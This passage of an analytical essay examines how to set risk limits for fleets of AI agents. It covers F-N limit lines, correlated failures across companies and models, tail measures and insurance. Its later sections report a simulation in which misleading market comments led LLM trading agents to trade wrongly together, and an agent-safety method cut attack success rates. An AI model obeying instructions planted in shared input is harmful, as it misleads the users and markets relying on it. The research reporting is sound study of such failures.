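The other is that the rule can reject a change that lowers everybody's risk. Suppose a regulator scores each day by the square of the number of errors, and Fleet B improves until it fails on only one day in 2,000. Each customer then faces half the risk they would face with Fleet A. But Fleet A's average score is about 110 and the improved Fleet B's is 50,000, so the regulator would choose Fleet A, although a customer who cared only about getting the right refund would choose Fleet B.

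Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, offers a more sympathetic account of aversion. It compares three risks to 1,000 people, each with one expected death:

- Everyone runs an independent 1 in 1,000 risk.
- There is a 1 in 10 chance that everyone faces a risk of 1 in 100, and otherwise nobody faces any.
- There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all 1,000 people die.

The standard deviations are about 1, 3 and 32 deaths. The middle case resembles a model update that is probably harmless but may raise the error rate for everyone.

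A person could dislike the bunched risks because many people might die together. Critics object that this seems to value a life more when others die at the same time. A person could also dislike having one draw decide everyone's fate, instead of having some influence over their own. Linnerooth-Buyer thinks this second attitude may be easier to defend. A driver can slow down, whereas somebody who lives near a reactor can do little about its safety. But this distinction gives little reason to prefer Fleet A, because its customers don't control the software's random errors either.

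Fairness therefore gives no general support for a steeper limit on agents, but it is a reason to check whether particular groups of customers get more errors. An F-N curve cannot show this because it records only how many people are affected.

### Harm that grows faster than the count

The remaining argument is that a large failure does extra damage of its own, even if each customer counts equally. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares a one in a million chance of 200 million deaths with the certainty of 200 deaths. The expected number of deaths is the same, but losing about two-thirds of the US population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. Rheinberger and Treich add that a disaster can destroy the courts and insurers that would normally help the victims.

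Extra damage from losses happening together is easy to confuse with damage from losses happening sooner. Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013), in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, simulated populations that lost the same number of people either at once or over several years. The populations lost more years of life from the sudden loss in nearly every case, partly because the victims would have had children. In the simplest example, five young adults in a population of 40 die either together or one per period, and the population loses 20 more units of life when they die together.

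But the whole difference of 20 arises because the sudden deaths happen earlier. Each death eventually lowers the population by two. Spreading the deaths out delays them by 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 periods, a total of ten, and each period of delay accounts for two of the 20. If the sudden loss were equally likely to fall in any of the five periods, the average difference would disappear. Fleet B's failures come at random times, so this argument doesn't count against it.

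Overwhelmed support staff are a better example. Suppose a team can correct 500 wrong refunds a day. It corrects Fleet A's ten errors the day they come in. After a total failure of Fleet B, the team needs 20 days to correct all the errors, and the average customer waits about ten. If each error costs €40 and each day of waiting adds €2, the failure costs €400,000 directly and another €200,000 in delays. Fleet B's errors cost €600 a day on average, compared with €400 for Fleet A's.

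Customers affected by the same failure can also make it worse for one another outside the company. One passenger stranded by a travel agent's software can find a hotel room, but 10,000 stranded in the same city would compete for rooms. Waymo's stalled cars had a similar effect when they blocked other traffic.

If the company becomes insolvent, its customers bear part of the loss. Suppose it has €250,000 to pay claims. After a total failure, it owes customers €400,000 for the errors alone, and €150,000 of that goes unpaid. Averaged over time, the company pays €250 a day with Fleet B and €400 with Fleet A, so it would save money by choosing Fleet B, even though that fleet can bankrupt it. Rheinberger and Treich describe the same weakness in industries where firms can't pay for a large accident, and note that governments may respond by making insurance compulsory. Compulsory insurance works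 only if insurers can bear the losses when many companies fail together.

Lost trust is the hardest of these harms to tie to a number of victims. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, argue that an accident's effect on society depends heavily on what it signals about the future, so one that harms few people can have immense consequences if it makes later accidents seem more likely or more serious. They therefore recommend modelling an accident's likely consequences in detail instead of using formulas that weigh it only by its number of deaths. A single leaked medical record could severely damage trust in an AI agent if it revealed a flaw in every copy. A failure that affected 10,000 customers might damage trust less if the company could show exactly what went wrong and that it could not happen again.

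This suggests a reply to the whole argument. The queue, the unpaid claims and the lost customers are consequences, so a company should estimate them and add them to the size of the loss. If it adds €200,000 for the queue, for example, it has already counted the extra harm of having all the errors on one day, and also applying a limit line with a slope of 2 to account for that harm would count it twice.

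Direct counting also avoids giving large failures too much weight. In the support example, bunching 10,000 errors into one failure makes each error 50% worse, which is about the same as giving a failure of n cases a weight of n^1.04. A weight of n² would treat that failure as 100 million separate errors.

It also shows how much a larger support team would help. If the company doubled the team, the average wait would fall to about five days and the cost of the queue to €100,000. A formula based on n alone would give the same harm for either team size. Nor would it show that the extra harm starts only when more than about 500 errors arrive on one day. Until then there is no queue, so the harm rises in proportion to the errors and then faster, which no line with a single slope describes well.

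Uncertainty about how often a shared fault occurs can be included in the same way. Suppose the company thinks Fleet B's failure rate is equally likely to be one day in 200 or one day in 10,000. Fleet B's expected number of errors is then 25.5 a day, almost all of it due to the higher rate. Even a neutral company should then prefer Fleet A.

Some consequences cannot be estimated, and a company might use a steeper slope as a rough allowance for them. The size of the allowance would still be a guess, but using one is defensible if the company states what it covers and leaves those consequences out of the loss figures.

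### When a shared fault is easier to put right

The comparison so far has assumed that Fleet B's failure lasts a whole day, but in practice somebody would probably notice it sooner. If the company stopped the agent after 27 minutes, as in Intercom's outage, the failure would affect about 190 customers instead of 10,000. With one such failure in 1,000 days, Fleet B's average would fall from ten errors a day to 0.19. Fleet A, still averaging ten, would make more than 50 times as many errors as Fleet B, because Fleet B's errors happen together and are therefore easier to notice and stop.

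A shared fault is also easier to trace and fix. If every refund goes wrong on Tuesday, engineers can look at what changed on Monday night, and if the cause was a bad prompt, reversing it fixes the agent for everyone. Ten unrelated errors may have ten causes, each with only one failed case to study, and correcting one may do nothing for the other nine.

Compensation is also easier after a total failure, because the company can use its logs to identify and repay everyone who used the agent that day. It might have to check all 10,000 cases to find Fleet A's ten errors. At €1 a case, it would spend €10,000 to find customers who had lost €400 in total. The company would probably wait for complaints instead, and some customers would never notice their loss. Those who did would have little power, since few people would sue over €40, whereas 10,000 people with the same complaint can attract a lawyer,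 a journalist or a regulator.

These advantages follow from reasoning about how such systems work, and nobody seems to have measured them in fleets of agents. They also depend on someone noticing the fault, and Anthropic took about three weeks to start investigating its routing error. Over three weeks, a fault that spoils 0.8% of 10,000 daily cases causes 1,680 extra errors, enough to do serious harm, yet it may be no easier to detect than scattered errors.

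Even then, the company may be able to make amends. If it has kept the logs, it can rerun the cases on the corrected software and repay the people whose refunds come out differently. This can make up for lost money, but not for the harm to a customer who followed bad medical advice three weeks ago or to someone who missed a deadline to appeal.

Irreversible harm does not in itself make bunching worse. Losing ten thousand family photographs is the same loss whether the agent deletes them in one night or over three years. But Fleet B loses much of its advantage when nobody can restore them, and early detection helps only if the damage takes time. An agent that tidies customers' storage might finish all 10,000 jobs in ten minutes, so an alarm that stopped it after 27 minutes would not prevent any of the deletions.

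## Whether a limit line gives consistent decisions

A limit line can give contradictory verdicts on fleets that have events of several sizes, as most do. Fleets A and B both touch the limit line 3,650/n and both average 3,650 errors a year, so a company that sees no case for a steeper slope might take this line as a fair limit on average harm. But the line matches the average only when all of a fleet's errors come in events of one size.

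### One point decides

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, objected that a regulator who uses a limit line looks at a single point of the F-N curve and ignores the rest. Their measure of how bad a system is can be written as

v = the largest value of F(n)/L(n)

where F(n) is the curve and L(n) is the height of the limit line at n. The system passes if v is 1 or less. The rest of the curve can move up or down without changing v, as long as no other point becomes the worst.

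Two systems with the same v can cause very different numbers of deaths, as Høj, an engineering consultant, shows in the slides *F-N Criterion lines*. In the example, the limit line is 0.01/n and both systems touch it without crossing it, so v is 1 for both. The first system has a single type of accident and causes 0.01 deaths a year. The second has accidents of every size, and its curve touches the line at every number of deaths up to 1,000. It causes 0.075 deaths a year, 7.5 times as many.

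The gap is wider for a fleet with 10,000 customers. If its curve followed the line 3,650/n at every size from 1 to 10,000, it would get the same score as Fleet A and Fleet B but make about 35,700 errors a year, nearly ten times as many as either.

Fleet C has the same defect in a milder form. Half its errors are scattered and half come from total failures, so each year it has about 1,825 events of size 1 and 0.1825 events of size 10,000. The limits are 3,650 events at the left end of the line and 0.365 at the right, so v is 0.5. Fleet C averages as many errors as each of the other two fleets, but its v is half theirs only because its errors come in two sizes. For the same reason, a company that already runs Fleet A could add Fleet B, double its errors to 7,300 a year, and exceed the line by only one part in 10,000.

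This particular verdict is easier to defend if the limit line has a slope of 2. Fleet B exceeds that line by a factor of 10,000 and Fleet C by 5,000. Someone who weighed each event by the square of its size would also judge Fleet C about half as bad as Fleet B, because the scattered errors would hardly count.

Jongejan (2008), in *How safe is safe enough?*, a thesis on Dutch safety policy, shows that no sensible way of weighing accidents by size can reproduce a limit line. Suppose a regulator finds a plant just acceptable when it kills n₁ people with probability p₁ and a larger number, n₂, with probability p₂. The regulator draws a line through the two points of its curve, at p₁ + p₂ and p₂. The owner then eliminates the larger accident. Under the same line, the smaller accident may now have a probability of p₁ + p₂. If U(n) is the badness of an accident with n deaths, the regulator must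 think the old and new plants equally bad:

p₁·U(n₁) + p₂·U(n₂) = (p₁ + p₂)·U(n₁)

This is true only if U(n₂) = U(n₁), which would make every fatal accident equally bad, regardless of size. In one of Jongejan's examples, a plant has a 1 in 100 chance of killing ten people and a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100. If the larger accident is eliminated, the line permits a probability of 0.0101 for the smaller one. A regulator who gave every death equal weight would allow 0.011, and one who weighted each accident by the square of its death toll would allow 0.02.

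### Two failures that add up to a pass

Evans and Verlander's second objection is that limit lines lead to inconsistent judgements. If two systems are each just tolerable, the two together should be just tolerable against the sum of their limits. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives a counterexample.

| | System 1 | System 2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
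| Accidents per year | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Deaths in each accident | 10 | 100 | 10 or 100 |
| Expected deaths per year | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Limit line | 1/n | 1/n | 2/n |
| v | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |

Together, the systems have 0.11 accidents a year with ten or more deaths, which is 0.55 of the combined limit of 2/10, or 0.2. For 100 or more deaths, the frequency is 0.01 a year and the limit is 0.02, a ratio of 0.5. The combination therefore seems to be well below its limit, although each system alone is at its own limit.

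The problem is worse for systems that fail separately, because merging them can make them pass. If both had 50% more accidents, v would be 1.5 for each, and a regulator would reject them. Under one owner, their combined v would be 0.825 and they would pass, although the same people would die in the same accidents. If the limits are added, two systems that pass separately can't fail together, because the combined ratio at each n lies between the two separate ones. They can fail together if the merged company gets only one limit of 1/n, since v is then 1.1 at the original accident rates.

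Evans and Verlander prefer the rule of minimising expected disutility. It comes from expected utility theory, which values a gamble by weighting the value of each outcome by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes this as the prevailing theory but lists attitudes to risk among the main challenges to it. A reader who rejects the theory still has to explain why a change of ownership should make two dangerous systems acceptable.

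### Ten products, ten limits

A company can exploit this dependence on boundaries. Suppose a fleet with 10,000 daily cases fails completely on one day in 100. It has 3.65 events a year of size 10,000, ten times as many as the line 3,650/n permits. The company then declares the fleet to be ten products with 1,000 customers each, and each product gets its own limit. Each product has 3.65 events a year of size 1,000, which is exactly the limit, so all ten pass, although every fault still reaches all 10,000 customers.

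Splitting a fleet into products makes the events smaller without making them more frequent for any product, unlike cutting one event into several. With k products, v falls by a factor of k^a, where a is the slope. Fleet B exceeds the line 3,650/n² by a factor of 10,000, but it would pass as 100 products of 100 customers each.

Dividing the limit among the products only partly fixes this. At a slope of 1, giving each of ten products a tenth of the line's height restores the original decision. At a slope of 2, each product in Fleet B would need a hundredth of the height. But if Fleet A were split the same way, each of its products would fail, with 365 errors a year against a limit of 36.5, even though Fleet A as a whole passes. The right division depends on how far the products share faults.

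The Dutch flood committee's derivation of a slope of 2 has the same problem. In TU Delft's account, the national limit is shared among independent locations, so the constant in each location's limit falls in proportion to the number of locations. If 1,000 sites all failed together, the standard deviation would grow with the number of sites instead of its square root, and the limit for each site would have to be 0.000001/n² instead of 0.001/n².

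Chemical companies had a similar loophole. Jongejan explains that a Dutch plant could split into smaller legal entities, each with its own limit on societal risk. Until 2004, the limit on individual risk discouraged this, because each new entity became a neighbour exposed to the other's accidents, and one of them would almost certainly have had to close. This deterrent doesn't apply to AI products that share a prompt, because they aren't exposed to one another's accidents as neighbouring plants are.

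The choice of unit can reverse a verdict even when nobody is trying to cheat. The Dutch line for transporting dangerous goods was 0.01/n² for each kilometre of road. Jongejan compares two routes of 25 kilometres. On the first, every kilometre just meets the line. On the second, one kilometre exceeds it fivefold and the rest have little risk. A per-kilometre test accepts the first route and rejects the second, although the second has a much lower total risk.

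For agents, it is better to draw one F-N curve for everything that a single fault can affect. If one edit to a prompt would change ten products, those products belong on the same curve, however the company labels them.

### Who should hold the limit

Ziosi and colleagues say that risk management starts with setting a system's boundaries, before estimating likelihood or severity. For a fleet, this means deciding whether the limit applies to the product, the company or the model provider. No regulator seems to have decided this for F-N limits on agents, so we have to reason it out.

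A product team writes the prompt and can reverse a bad change quickly. But it may not know which other products depend on the same tools, and a limit for each product gives teams a reason to split a product into several. A limit for the whole company removes that reason. The company also handles complaints and pays compensation, so it is well placed to estimate how much harm an error does.

Limits set for each company still don't account for faults in a model they share. Suppose ten companies, each with 10,000 daily cases, use the same provider's model, and all of them meet their limits. One bad update could fail 100,000 customers, but no company's curve extends past 10,000. Only the provider could draw a curve covering all ten, though it may not know whether a wrong answer cost somebody €40 or led to a missed dose of medicine.

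*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no explicit general tolerance for risk in the framework it graded, and advised the company to state the most risk it would accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of simulated financial markets, argues for auditing how much deployed models fail together, as well as evaluating each model.

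Each limit is best assigned to whoever can introduce the fault and undo it. Companies would be responsible for faults in their prompts, tools and documents, and providers for faults in weights and serving. A provider could count the cases affected by a fault and ask its customers how much harm it did in a typical case.

The limit must also account for a company's size. If every company had the same limit line, one that grew from 10,000 to 100,000 daily cases would fail it through scattered errors alone, even though each customer was as safe as before. Jongejan proposes dividing a national limit according to the amount of hazardous material each site or route handles. In a hypothetical network of six roads, the route with 36% of the traffic gets 36% of the permitted frequency. Jongejan admits that this is a rough substitute for comparing what it costs to reduce risk in each place.

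Dividing by the number of cases would be the equivalent for agents, but with a slope of 1, the limit would then place no extra restriction on serving more customers with one prompt. A fleet with ten times as many customers would get a line ten times as high, so it would be allowed to fail completely as often as the smaller fleet.

### Other ways to set the limit

A regulator could replace the limit line with a different measure of the whole curve. The table shows several such measures for the three fleets over one year, with each fault counted as one event.

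| Measure | Fleet A | Fleet B | Fleet C |
|---|---|---|---|
| v, against the line 3,650/n | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average errors | 3,650 | 3,650 | 3,650 |
| Expected disutility, power 1.04 | 3,650 | 5,300 | 4,500 |
| Expected disutility, power 2 | 3,650 | 36.5 million | 18.3 million |
| Mean plus 3 standard deviations | 3,830 | 21,770 | 16,460 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5% of years | 3,775 | 21,350 | 15,000 |
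| Largest event | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

**Expected disutility** gives each event a weight and adds up the results:

D = sum of f(n)·n^a

where f(n) is the yearly frequency of events with exactly n errors. With a = 1, D is the average number of errors. With a = 2, each total failure of Fleet B counts as 100 million errors, and 0.365 of them a year gives 36.5 million. Because D is a sum, merging two systems simply adds their scores. In the counterexample, with a = 1, each system scores 1 against a limit of 1, and together they score 2 against a limit of 2.

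The power is hard to choose. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022), a survey of decisions under uncertainty, warns that the right disutility function is hard to determine and that decisions based on a complicated one are hard to explain. Høj shows that a power of 2 quickly produces very large penalties. If one death counts as 7 million Swiss francs, an accident with 1,000 deaths counts as 7 trillion, while the world's yearly output is below 100 trillion. Likewise, if a wrong refund costs €40, a total failure of Fleet B would count as €4 billion. A power of 1.04, which roughly fits the earlier example of an overwhelmed support team, gives a far smaller penalty.

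The sum also depends on a well-defined event and on good estimates of how often rare events occur. Rheinberger and Treich report that Bedford thinks the usual conversion of frequencies into probabilities is wrong for rare events. According to Jongejan, Bedford also argues that the parameter *a* measures how strongly people dislike large accidents, not risk aversion in the sense of expected utility theory.

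**Mean plus k standard deviations** is the flood committee's rule:

Score = E + k·σ

With k = 3, Fleet A scores 3,650 + 3 × 60, or about 3,830, and Fleet B scores 3,650 + 3 × 6,040, or about 21,770. The company can work from yearly totals, so it needs only their average and standard deviation and doesn't have to define an event.

But the standard deviation is easy to get wrong. The 2024 edition of TU Delft's textbook gives 0.1 instead of 1.0 for an accident that kills 100 people together. A later edition corrects this to 0.995 but keeps the formula for independent deaths. It also now gives 0.0099 for the accident with one death, where the correct value is 0.0995. Someone who used the formula for independent deaths for Fleet B would get a standard deviation of 60 and conclude that it was no riskier than Fleet A.

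Even with a correct standard deviation, the score can get worse when an agent improves. Suppose an agent makes exactly 10,000 errors every year. Its standard deviation is zero, so it scores 10,000. Engineers then improve it so that one year in ten, at random, has no errors. The average falls to 9,000, but the standard deviation rises to 3,000 and the score to 18,000. A limit of 15,000 would allow the old agent and forbid the new one, even though the change leaves no customer worse off.

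The rule also misses some important differences between fleets. Two fleets from an earlier example, both with a correlation of 0.01, each score about 5,500, although one makes only about 110 errors on a bad day and the other can fail in all 10,000 cases.

**Expected shortfall** looks directly at bad years:

ES = average number of errors in the worst 5% of years

For Fleet A this is 3,775, hardly more than in an ordinary year. For Fleet B it is about 21,350, because almost all of its worst years have two total failures and a few have more. Expected shortfall would not penalise the improvement in the last example, because a year without errors can't make the worst years worse.

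Expected shortfall is weak because which fleet looks worse can depend on the percentage chosen. For the two fleets with a correlation of 0.01, expected shortfall in the worst 5% of years is about 5,000 for the fleet with frequent small failures and 4,500 for the fleet that can fail completely. In the worst 0.1% of years, it is less than 6,000 for the first and more than 13,000 for the second. A company could choose a percentage that made its own fleet look good.

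The calculation also needs the whole upper end of the distribution. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of AI agents in finance, notes that the standard tail measures assume stable distributions and known correlations. A company that changes its agent every two weeks doesn't have a stable distribution or known correlations.

Engineers already use tail measures inside single agents. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that estimates the range of possible harm before each step of a task and gives the worst outcomes the most weight. All the steps share one risk budget, so a risky early step leaves less for later ones. In one set of tests with the Llama3-70B model, this cut the share of successful attacks from 87.75% to 43.5%. But the budget covers only one agent's task. If the program that scores the risks had a fault, 10,000 copies of the agent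 could each appear to stay within budget while all of them failed.

**A hard cap** limits the size of an event regardless of how often it happens:

largest possible event ≤ B

A cap on the number of customers a single fault can affect is a vertical line on an F-N graph. With a cap of 1,000, Fleet A passes and Fleets B and C fail. Applying the cap doesn't require estimating probabilities, which is a great advantage when an estimate would take decades of records. The company only has to show that no single fault can affect more than 1,000 customers. This is an engineering question, though a hard one if the groups share a prompt or a model.

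A cap needs to be paired with a limit on average harm, because a fleet that failed 1,000 customers every day would pass the cap despite making 365,000 errors a year. But Fleet B would fail the cap even if it broke down only once in a million years.

*RADE* (2026), a proposal for deciding when to use a language model, combines the two kinds of rule. It subtracts the expected cost of failures from the value of the work when those failures can be priced, and sets separate budgets for harms that can't. A company with a refund agent could likewise count lost money and queues in its average loss, and separately cap damage such as deleted records.

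### What a line is still good for

A limit line can help decide which systems need a closer look. Between 2001 and 2004, HSE made rough estimates of societal risk around every British site covered by the major hazard rules. UKOPA's *societal risk seminar* (2009), a notice for a meeting of industry and officials, reports that about 55 sites seemed likely to need new policies on safety measures and nearby building. HSE's *Development of an intermediate societal risk methodology* describes a quicker method that HSE also commissioned, because full curves take a lot of work. For this purpose, a line has to pick out the sites that deserve more study, and ranking those sites correctly matters less.

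A line with a slope of 1 is well suited to judging the average number of errors a year because its mistakes are predictable. That average is the sum of the curve's values. The first n values are each at least F(n), so the average is at least n·F(n). If the curve is above 3,650/n at any point, the fleet must average more than 3,650 errors a year. A failed test is reliable evidence that the average is too high, even if the company knows only that one point. A pass is weaker evidence, since a fleet of 10,000 customers could pass and still average almost ten times 3,650 errors a year. Once the company knows the whole curve, it can add up the values and no longer needs the line to judge the average.

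Regulators often go further than this. Rheinberger and Treich describe a two-step procedure in which regulators first discard every option that fails the criterion and then compare the costs and benefits of the rest. Rheinberger and Treich object that such criteria lack a good theoretical basis. If the slope is steep or the unit is badly chosen, the first step can remove the best option before anyone looks at its costs, as it would with Jongejan's second road.

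According to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*, Dutch officials thought it more important for risk calculations to be comparable between sites than to be exactly right, and from 2008 they required every site to use the same software. But the calculations used standard failure rates, so a company got no credit for extra safety equipment. A standard fault rate for AI agents would likewise give a company no credit for testing its updates unusually well.

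The Danish review found no specific argument for a slope of exactly 2. It suggested that a slope of 1 might suit accidents with up to about five deaths, and a steeper slope might suit accidents with more than 500 to 1,000. According to the review, such changes would probably make little practical difference, because chemical sites usually exceed the line somewhere in the middle. This reasoning does not apply to a fleet like B or C, because the decision about large failures depends on the far right end of the curve, where the company has the least data.

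## Failures shared by different companies and models

A fault in a model can reach the customers of every company that rents it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together hold more than 80% of the market for models that businesses rent, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a plan for insuring AI agents (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026).

### Every company passes and the total fails

Suppose ten companies each handle 10,000 cases a day, and each fails completely on one day in 1,000, like Fleet B. Each company's limit line is 36.5 million/n², and its F-N curve just touches that line at 10,000 errors. Adding the ten limits gives 365 million/n² for the group. Whether the group stays within that limit depends on whether the companies have separate faults or share one through their model provider.

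| | Ten separate faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Events per year | 3.65 | 0.365 |
| Errors in each event | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Average errors per year | 36,500 | 36,500 |
| Events of that size the combined line permits | 3.65 | 0.0365 |

The group just meets its limit if the companies have separate faults (ignoring the rare days when two fail together), but exceeds it tenfold if they share a fault, even though each company's own curve is the same in both cases. If k identical companies always fail together, they exceed the sum of their limits by a factor of k^(a−1), where a is the slope.

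At a slope of 1 that factor is 1, so a regulator who cares only about average harm would not object to the shared fault. The fault matters to someone who has adopted a steeper line or a cap on event size, and to anyone, such as an insurer, who has a fixed sum of money to pay for the damage.

None of the ten companies can see the whole event. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a study of four regulatory systems by lawyers at Queen Mary University of London, explains that a developer knows its model's limitations but not how customers will use it. A company that uses the model knows its own business but may never hear of those limitations, because its suppliers may keep them confidential or be unaware of them. Some risks appear only when several suppliers' products work together.

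Small faults are especially easy to miss. Suppose ten companies each have about ten scattered errors a day, with a standard deviation of 3.2, and a model update adds five more at each company. A day with 15 errors is unremarkable for one company, but the total across all ten rises from 100 to 150, and its standard deviation is only 10. A provider with all ten counts would probably notice the fault on the first day, but only if the companies reported their errors promptly and counted them the same way.

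### Different models, same mistakes

Companies that rent AI models from different providers don't share weights or servers. The models may still have the same weaknesses, because developers train them on much of the same text.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models agree whenever both are right, so they measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among three wrong answers. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choices.

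More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers. Sharing a developer added about two percentage points to this agreement on the first leaderboard and seven on the second, but had no clear effect when 20 models rated job applicants. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

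They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor matches for the job. But if any were unfairly rejected by every firm, no firm would know, because each sees only its own rejections.

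Random guessing is a weak baseline for judging how often models agree, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and some questions are harder. Suppose two models each get 10% of easy questions wrong and 50% of hard ones, and there are equally many of each. Even if their errors are otherwise unrelated, both are wrong on 13% of questions, while their average error rate of 30% would suggest 9%. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about excessive agreement can change drastically depending on the choice of baseline, models and questions.

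In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used a stricter baseline. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they estimated how tempting each wrong answer was from the other 36 models' responses, then scored the pair's shared errors on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. To measure how alike two models were, they compressed samples of the models' writing together, since a compressor saves more space when two texts share patterns. The most similar pairs scored 0.167 on average and the least similar 0.086, so even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance predicted. Some of that excess may come from hard questions, because the baseline uses each model's overall error rate.

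Coding agents share mistakes as well. In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 people independently write the same program, which decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and found that the programs failed together more often than chance would explain. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with agents from several companies, running 48 programs on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

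The count of 429 understates the bunching, because an input on which two programs fail counts the same as one on which 16 do. In the experiment, 27 programs never failed. The other 21 make 210 pairs, and in 121 of them both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. That total requires 16 programs with identical failures, which make 120 pairs, and two others that match each other. The most common mistake was to compute the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them. Agents from different companies made it in all three programming languages. The difficulty of the task is probably part of the cause, since human programmers also fail together.

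High correlations can also result from how a study measures error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. By that definition, two forecasters who answer 50% to everything have perfectly correlated errors, even if they have nothing else in common. The models had probably also seen some of the outcomes in their training data.

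Together, these studies are good evidence that different models share many weaknesses. But these weaknesses usually produce scattered errors, because two companies' customers ask different things on different days. A large simultaneous failure also requires a common trigger, such as a change in tax law that every model misreads.

### Agents that trade on the same news

Agents trading in a financial market often face the same case, because they see the same prices and news at the same time. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, by Jillian Ross and colleagues at MIT and Harvard, examines trading by language models.

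Ross and colleagues first gave seven models 64 scenarios in which each model decided how much of a share to buy or sell. The scenarios varied the gap between the share's price and its true value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. They averaged five answers per scenario and fitted a line that predicted each model's trades from the gap alone. They called the predicted part of each trade corrective, because buying an underpriced share moves its price towards the true value. The rest of the trade was the model's response to everything else.

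The remainders of different models tended to rise and fall together, especially when the models were more capable. The researchers measured capability with a general knowledge test and a ranking based on people's preferences, and both measures significantly predicted how closely the remainders moved together (p ≤ 0.001). Having the same provider was not a significant predictor.

This correlation limits how much averaging can help, and it keeps a large fleet's errors from evening out. The variance of the remainder was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging more models could not reduce it below 0.010. The ratio of the two implies an average correlation of roughly 0.48. Averaging any number of such models would therefore reduce the variance no further than averaging about two independent ones (1/0.48).

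Copies of a single model can be even more alike. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of agents that ran on the same model, measured over 50 questions. Ten such agents are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

The result about providers is weaker than it looks, because it rests on very few pairs of models from the same company. The study's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three such pairs. A sample that small could easily miss the modest effect that Kim and colleagues found. The p-values for capability are probably too small, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models and so are not independent. Part of the capability result may also reflect steadier answers from stronger models, since random variation in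 weaker models' answers would lower their correlation with other models.

A shared remainder may also not be an error, since it can be sensible to respond to a trend or an analyst. To see the consequences, Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one share over 100 rounds. The share's true value rose from 100 to 120 in round 33 and fell to 90 in round 66. In each run, agents based on one model traded alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random.

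When the agents' information was accurate, their agreement helped keep the price close to its true value. For all three models tested, the gap between the two shrank as agents made up a larger share of the traders. With only agents and no noise traders, the average gap was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini did best because it traded most aggressively when the price was wrong.

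The researchers then added eight market comments to what every agent saw in each round. Vague comments that pointed in different directions did no harm. In another version, all eight comments said the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower estimate. When only agents traded, the average gap was then five to seven times as large as when only noise traders did. Every order had moved the price towards the true value under the vague comments, but under the misleading ones 68% of Gemini's orders did so, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's.

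This is strong evidence that bad information in a common source can mislead many agents at once. But each simulated market contained only one type of language model, so the experiment doesn't show that agents from rival companies would fail together. The agents were also partly obeying an instruction in the comments, and Ross and colleagues did not test how the effect changes with the number of traders. They suggest, but have not tested, that similar problems could arise in medical billing, where hospitals' agents try to maximise claims and insurers' agents try to reduce them.

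They also point out that each company has good reason to choose the most capable model available, even if everyone would be safer with a more varied mix. A company that chose a weaker model to add variety would bear all the disadvantages and get little of the benefit.

### Why insurers can't pool a shared fault

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of a €1 million claim. The insurer expects to pay €100 million a year, and if the claims are independent, the standard deviation is about €10 million. With €130 million, it could pay the claims in almost any year. Doubling the number of customers doubles the expected claims but raises the standard deviation by only 41%, so the insurer needs less spare money per customer.

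If all 10,000 companies use one model and a single fault causes all their claims, the average is still €100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €10 billion in the other. Premiums set at the average cost would take a century to cover that bill, and the fault could occur in the first year. More customers don't help, because each adds another €1 million to the same bill.

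Insurers cover some losses that occur together, such as hurricane damage, by holding capital, spreading their business across regions and buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Spreading business across regions helps less with a faulty model, which can affect customers on every continent. Trout and colleagues expect AI catastrophes costing in the low tens of billions of dollars to strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity.

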